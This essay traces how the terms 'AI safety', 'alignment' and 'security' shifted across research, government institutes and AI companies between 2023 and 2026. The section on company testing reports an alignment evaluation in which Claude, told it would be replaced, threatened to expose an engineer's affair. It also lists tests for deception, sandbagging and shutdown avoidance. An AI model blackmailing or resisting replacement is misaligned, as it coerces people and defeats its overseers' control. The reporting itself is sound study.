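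In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) used the published research to argue for a broad meaning of "AI safety". They thought that tying the term to existential risk could shut out researchers who come to the subject for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, most peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to train a program to classify images when some of the training images are mislabeled. Only some of the papers in the smallest group discussed existential risk directly.

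Their method favored this result. They searched for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robust classification could qualify without using the phrase "AI safety". They included few preprints and, as they acknowledge, nothing from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where people discuss catastrophic risk most. Their search also ended in November 2023. The review shows that much research fits a broad meaning of "AI safety", which few people on either side would deny.

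### What a separate name protects

The best reply to these critics is that a separate name stops people from counting a hard problem as solved because they have made progress on easier ones. Suppose a company makes its chatbot less biased and its image classifier more reliable. These changes reduce harm, and under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition the company can truthfully report progress in AI safety, even if it has learned nothing about whether a far more capable system would let people shut it down. A donor or government minister who asks about progress in AI safety will hear about the chatbot. By Wei Dai's 2018 estimate, so few people worked on the harder problem that it could easily be overlooked.

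Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate part of this reply. They say that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. Under their definition, it will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work does, though they suspect that it doesn't prevent more.

This assumes that people would rank projects by the harm they prevent, but people often rank them by what they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A method that reduces bias this year is hard to compare fairly with a theory of how to correct a superintelligence, because nobody can test the theory yet. But this also counts against the people who want a separate name, because if nobody can test a field's results, its members can keep asking for priority however little they achieve.

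The dispute over words reflects a disagreement about the risk itself. Bristow and colleagues report a worry among people focused on catastrophic risk that addressing only present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. The comparison is a good one if catastrophe is a real danger. People in AI ethics generally think the chance of uncontrollable AI is negligible for the foreseeable future, and if they are right, present harms are what matter.

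The critics also assume that attention to one kind of harm takes attention from the other. Häggström points out that alarm about extinction could instead lead people to take all of AI's dangers more seriously. He cites a study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after that spring's publicity about extinction, though he does not consider this conclusive, since much else changed that year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety gave more support to addressing the problems of AI ethics. Häggström also found that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side, though he admits that his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety.

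### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "power-seeking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" and "worker surveillance". They kept the papers that contained at least one keyword and that a language model then judged to be mainly about safety or ethics. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and only 609 contained both.

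Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same camp. If two camps of similar size mixed freely, about half would be.

The camps may be less separate than this suggests, because more than half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of collaborations involving safety researchers stayed within the camp, as did 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers. These figures are exactly consistent with the overall 83.1% if every author counts as either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to a side.

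Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps. Their detailed results instead cover authors, and are based on the shortest chains of co-authors linking a person in one camp to a person in the other. The best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of these chains. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people with very many co-authors, not from the divide between the camps.

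Another of their measures also suggests a modest gap. They found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. However, the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was only 15.0%, so by this measure they were less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

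The study provides little evidence about the effect of names. It sorts researchers into camps by hand-picked keywords, and the safety list includes "testing", "AI robustness" and "prompt injection", so many people in the "safety" camp may work on reliability without any interest in extinction. The data begin in 2020, six years after MIRI adopted "alignment" and four years after "Concrete Problems", so they cannot show whether the fields were closer earlier. Even a wide separation would not show that the names caused it. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of technology, and the other side to control theory and a community motivated by existential risk. People with such different training would probably have gone to different conferences whatever they called their work.

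In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content, rather than the authorship, of 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. A language model scored how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the ideas of both. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged", meaning they mentioned the other field at most in passing and did not connect the two fields' concerns. Of the other 163, 72 placed the concerns of both fields side by side, 59 tried to join them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, which fits Häggström's impression.

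Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether it is deliberate, since a researcher who writes about bias in hiring software has no particular reason to mention rogue AI. The scores are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' own judgments at first agreed with the model's at only 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgments.

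### The same topics with different questions

They also found that AI ethics and AI safety share many topics but approach them differently. Both fields study how to explain the behavior of AI systems, but ethics researchers often ask whether someone denied a loan by a program gets an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers more often ask whether they can see enough of what happens inside a model to monitor and control it. Both also study what happens when a system meets data unlike its training data. Ethics researchers want to know whether it stays fair, and safety researchers whether it still works. Because these questions are related, a reader can easily miss the difference.

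Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call value alignment an "overloaded notion", and it is also where the fields meet most directly. Reward modeling, as in RLHF, was a topic in about 10% of the disengaged papers, 25% of those that tried to join the fields, and 38% of those that attacked the other side. Researchers who wanted to join the fields used such methods to ask whose values a system should have, while those who attacked the other side doubted that anyone could combine contested values into a single target. None of the 91 papers in these last two groups dealt with robustness against attacks, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

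So an ambiguous word may have given the two fields something to argue about. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is more critical of ambiguity and recommends a standard vocabulary, because "alignment" can refer to one user or to the values of society, and "control" can mean steering AI in general or a specific set of guardrails for AGI. A standard vocabulary would make papers easier to compare, but it would not settle which meaning a word should have.

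Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for joint work on particular problems, not a merger of the fields. They warn that forcing the two communities together could dilute what each does well. Catastrophic-risk researchers make a similar argument in reply to Harding and Kirk-Giannini.

### The car that changes lanes

Safety engineers raise an objection that applies to both present and future systems. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that people in AI have confused safety with a system doing what it is supposed to do. In engineering, a system requirement states what someone needs a system to do. Khlaaf classifies value alignment as a system requirement because human values are among those needs. Engineers derive safety requirements by asking what harm the system could do, including when it does exactly what its makers wanted.

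Her example is an automated car that has to make a turn. The system requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane beforehand. The safety requirement is that it must not cross into a lane if doing so would force another road user, traveling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared.

Suppose the automated car is moving at 10 meters per second and another car is coming up in the next lane at 20. If the other driver brakes at 2 meters per second squared, the other car takes five seconds to slow to the automated car's speed, and the gap shrinks by 25 meters in that time. Ignoring the driver's reaction time, the automated car may therefore pull out only if the gap is at least 25 meters. If it pulls out with a gap of 15 meters, the other driver has to brake at 3.3 meters per second squared to avoid a collision, so the automated car has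 met its system requirement but broken its safety requirement. If it waits and misses the turn, it has met the safety requirement but broken the system requirement.

Engineers define a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and they assess its risk by the severity and likelihood of that harm. Khlaaf applies this method to discrimination too. One hazard she assesses is a language model whose answers harm or benefit some groups of people more than others, and she rates its severity as critical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that bias can be a safety problem, but they reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of engineering.

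Khlaaf says that AI developers have neglected safety by treating it as the same thing as alignment. She is right about anyone who does this, but Christiano and Critch did not, since an AI that met their definitions of alignment could still be unsafe. It is also less clear that her objection applies to Russell's value alignment. People value not crashing, so a car that forces others to brake hard is arguably not aligned with their values. Khlaaf would answer that even a system with good intentions has hazards that nobody has thought of, and someone has to look for them. Yudkowsky's broad definition could include that search, but only by making safety engineering part of alignment.

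Her method is harder to apply to the systems that worry Yudkowsky. It begins with an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system should work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators approve a particular design of aircraft, not vehicles in general, and Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to begin by assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. But an AGI is general-purpose by definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to harm from AI agents that act on their own. Such an agent might, for example, try to hide its faults from the people inspecting it.

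### Who decides what is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, turned the complaint about words into a political one. An international standard defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and they ask who decides what is tolerable. They take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks and let others decide whether to accept them. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equal to the risks people normally accept in daily life.

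Nate Soares's rough standard for a safe AGI, a 50% chance of a billion deaths, shows how far apart the two traditions are, although he did not consider that risk acceptable. In a world of eight billion people, it is an average risk of about 6% per person, more than 600 times Starr's annual limit.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping safety engineering terms but changing their meanings. One example is the "safety case", traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Someone other than whoever makes the argument has already decided how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the safety case to decide this, which lets the company both set the standard and argue that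 it has met it.

They also criticize proposals for safety cases that would argue that a model will not try to undermine its developers' safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe". These proposals give no probabilities and do not define a catastrophe. Engineering standards are much more specific. At the strictest of four levels, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and at the least strict, at most once in ten.

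According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the new meanings have also made safety easier to dismiss. They quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that Vance could set safety against reliable power plants because the word "safety" had lost its connection with engineering.

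They are less convincing when they claim that "AI safety" proponents use existential risk and an arms race with China as pretexts for speeding up the military use of AI. Some companies do appeal to competition with China, but many of the people most worried about extinction want AI to slow down. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI came to favor international bans on dangerous technology.

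Starr's approach also requires an estimate of the risk. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of other valves, but no such records exist for superintelligence. Khlaaf herself calls the probability of failure an open problem even for existing AI systems. A regulator who applied her standards strictly might have to refuse permission for an AGI until someone could supply a credible estimate, and Bensinger would probably support that decision.

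## Names used by governments and AI companies, 2023–2026

Vance made his remark about "hand-wringing" in Paris in February 2025, at the third in a series of international summits on AI. The British government had held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. None of the next three had "safety" in the title: the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

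At the Bletchley summit, "safety" had a broad meaning. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there and, as eWeek recalls, gave it the goal to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to people losing control of AI altogether. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Its first full edition, from January 2025, divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and listed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions.

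The report covered only general-purpose AI, so it left out self-driving cars, but it did include bias. These are the two usual examples of how "AI safety" became too broad. Governments had limited the kind of AI the report covered without limiting the kinds of harm, which is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend.

By the Paris summit, the hosts had little interest in any of these risks. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes discussions of Bengio's report in a back room and hastily organized talks on companies' safety frameworks in nearby hotels. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Present harms also got little attention, so the attention that catastrophic risk had lost did not go to AI ethics.

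### Britain chooses "security"

The British and American governments refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Britain objected that it lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A few days later, on February 14, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

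The official reason for the new name, given in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) gave Parliament's science committee the same reason in a letter.

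Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the goal of exploring all the risks, unless the staff had never done much work on bias. In that case, Kyle could remove bias from the remit without changing what they did.

Kyle still counted AI escaping human control among the risks. In a statement to Parliament on February 24, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he cited Bengio's report and warned that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves". So the new name marked a loss of interest in AI ethics more than in catastrophic risk.

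Some outsiders thought more had changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* announced that "AI Safety Is Dead" and that the institute would now work on cyber threats, though Kyle's list of threats was much longer. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, responded with *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). The statement took the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward the use of AI in defense. The government described the partnership's purpose as assessing the risks of AI.

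Krueger, who had helped direct the institute's research, suspects a political motive. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that the Trump administration and technology interests had attacked "AI safety" by associating it with "wokeness", and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security". The timing and the promise not to focus on bias or freedom of speech are consistent with this. But Kyle never gave this as a reason, and Krueger does not cite anyone who took part in the decision.

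The AI Security Institute kept using the word "alignment". In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended. It describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that would also have fit its old name.

### What "AI security" means

Engineers usually distinguish safety, which is mostly about accidents, from security, which is about deliberate harm. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot misreads a balance and a customer misses a mortgage payment as a result, the bank has a safety problem. If a thief tricks the chatbot into revealing the customer's account details, the bank has a security problem.

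In computer science, "AI security" has mostly meant defending AI systems from people like this thief. They might also tamper with a model's training data, steal the model, or hide instructions for it in a web page. In Kyle's examples, the AI is the criminal's tool rather than the target. The same thief might use a perfectly secure chatbot to write letters that persuade the bank's customers to hand over their passwords.

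With this use of "security", misuse became the British government's main subject, although some earlier definitions had excluded it. Bensinger had avoided "AI safety" in 2017 because people used it to include misuse, and Byrnes excluded deliberate misuse from "AGI safety".

Kyle's warning about "the models themselves" stretches the word further, since the AI is then the adversary rather than a target or tool. The word still fits an AI that hides its aims from its testers, because such an AI acts like a spy, and people who catch spies know more about deception than bridge inspectors do. It fits badly when the AI is not an adversary, as with a well-meaning AGI that misjudges a repair to the power grid or the obedient AGIs in the displacement case.

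### The American institute

On June 3, 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

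CAISI was to be the AI industry's main government contact, develop voluntary standards, and test models for abilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden "malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries and oppose foreign regulations it considered burdensome to American companies.

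Commentators disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw the change as a shift from reducing long-term risk toward innovation, speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

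Both were partly right. Government scientists would still test whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and would still work with the companies voluntarily. But Lutnick did not mention the risk that an American model might pursue goals of its own. The word "demonstrable" also excludes the risk of a rogue superintelligence, which no one can demonstrate before someone has built one. A year later Trump signed another order on advanced AI, and its title in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), pairs "innovation" with "security".

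### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He had told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes and that the order mentions no other consultation.

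The order Trump signed on September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. The reason given, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), is that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence.

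The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The term therefore covers programs that recommend films as well as advanced systems. MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, used the word in Bostrom's much narrower sense.

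"Superintelligence" acquired its federal meaning in a day, with an exact definition, whereas "safety" and "alignment" changed gradually as thousands of people used them a little differently. The federal change is therefore easier to see and to reverse. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition that Congress could put into law.

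Compliance has been uneven. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" still had "AI" in their names. On its page for *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government promises American dominance in SI but links to the "Presidential AI Challenge". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

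The two senses of "superintelligence" could lead people to misunderstand one another about policy. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He must have meant the word in something like Bostrom's sense, because the federal sense covers nearly all AI and would have made the pause redundant. Under the order, an agency commenting on his proposal has no separate word for what he wants to ban.

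### The Paris Call

The word "safety" returned to the title of an international declaration in November 2026 in Paris, where officials had paid it little attention 21 months earlier. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, companies and researchers on November 9 that produced the declaration, published in English as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The title of the French version, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), uses only "sécurité", because that noun ordinarily covers both ideas. The French text does distinguish them in its first sentence, which calls for AI that is "sûre, sécurisée", or "safe, secure" in the English version.

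The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) names two main concerns. One is dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment is one cause of danger among several here, much as Christiano had made control one part of safety in 2016. The declaration does not mention bias or discrimination.

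Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training, and acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", in which someone modifies a downloadable model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The modified model may be more aligned than before by Christiano's definition, because it does what its user wants, but few people would call it safer.

The declaration names a network of government institutes as a source of help with these evaluations. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the institutes' work but not its purpose, which may suit the group because its American member has also dropped "safety" from its name.

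OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government signed the Paris Call, according to the Dutch government, which lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

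### Teams and tests at the companies

AI companies have used both words at once, usually for different teams. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team had four years to work out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI used "alignment" for this long-term problem and presented the work as an addition to its existing work on the "safety" of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation.

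The arrangement lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic to work on much the same problem, where his new team was called Alignment Science. Anthropic made a separate group, now called Safeguards, responsible for preventing misuse of its released models.

Google DeepMind used both words in the name of its AGI Safety & Alignment team. In August 2024 the team, which Rohin Shah helps to lead, described itself as the company's main team for technical work on existential risk. The "alignment" half studied questions such as how people can supervise an AI that is better than they are at a task. The other half, called Frontier Safety, tested whether models had dangerous abilities. Both words referred to catastrophic risk here, but a model with good motives could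 still fail a Frontier Safety test because it knew too much about weapons.

The reports that companies publish with new models show the difference in more detail. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its report's chapter on safeguards covered whether the model refused harmful requests, protected children and treated groups of people fairly. Another chapter covered dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A third, the "alignment assessment", was about what the model might do on its own initiative. The testers looked for hidden goals, deception, deliberate underperformance and attempts to avoid being shut down.

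In one of the alignment tests, Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails showing that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. The testers had designed the situation to leave it few other options, so the result does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. They were looking for behavior, such as blackmail, that no customer had asked for and that a more capable model would not necessarily do less.

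This usage is much closer to Christiano's meaning than the InstructGPT paper's was. Anthropic's testers classified most harmful requests under "safeguards" and used "alignment" mainly for the model's motives. So while the word was spreading as a name for RLHF, specialists at the same companies also used it in something like its older sense, for behavior that would matter most in a much more powerful system.

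### MIRI and Christiano

MIRI still calls the technical problem "alignment", but it now puts the danger first. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes their worry more plainly than any name they had used for the research. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that governments should stop companies from building one. The name of the research matters less to MIRI now that its main request is for this halt rather than for more research.

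In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where he was to test advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security. Under his own definitions, this was safety work and not alignment. A year later, Lutnick's Commerce Department described the same kind of testing without calling it "safety".

### The researcher who only does alignment

These changes help explain why the researcher assured Krueger that they did only alignment and not "crazy safety stuff". Five years earlier, Krueger would have expected the reverse. In 2021 he had described "alignment" as the term more specific to existential risk, so someone who wanted to sound sensible would have done better to say they worked on safety.

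Krueger's political explanation is that opponents of regulation have used "safety" to dismiss a wide range of concerns, from unemployment and killer robots to extinction, by treating them all as "woke". He thinks this was easier because much early work on language models, whether called safety or alignment, had tried to reduce racial and gender bias. He adds that later studies found the models biased against conservatives, so both parties could have been concerned about bias.

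This explanation fits the official statements better than it fits the researcher. Lutnick complained of censorship, and the British government promised to leave freedom of speech alone. A researcher who depends on government money or wants a job at a cautious company might well avoid a word that politicians dislike. But "crazy" sounds more like a description of people who expect AI to kill everyone than of a test for gender bias. Krueger himself observes that "AI safety" has again become shorthand for existential safety, though it also covers other concerns.

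A simpler explanation does not involve politics. By 2026, someone who trained chatbots to follow instructions could call the work "alignment" without implying any view about extinction. If that person had heard "safety" mostly from people who warned of catastrophe, "alignment" would have sounded less alarming. Krueger does not report the researcher's reasons or what kind of alignment the researcher worked on, and the contrast with five years earlier is his guess. If politics were the main cause, researchers should have begun to avoid "safety" around 2025, mostly in the United States, whereas the effect of chatbots should have appeared soon after InstructGPT in 2022 and in other countries too. A single conversation is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Krueger is not sure how much the political attacks have achieved.
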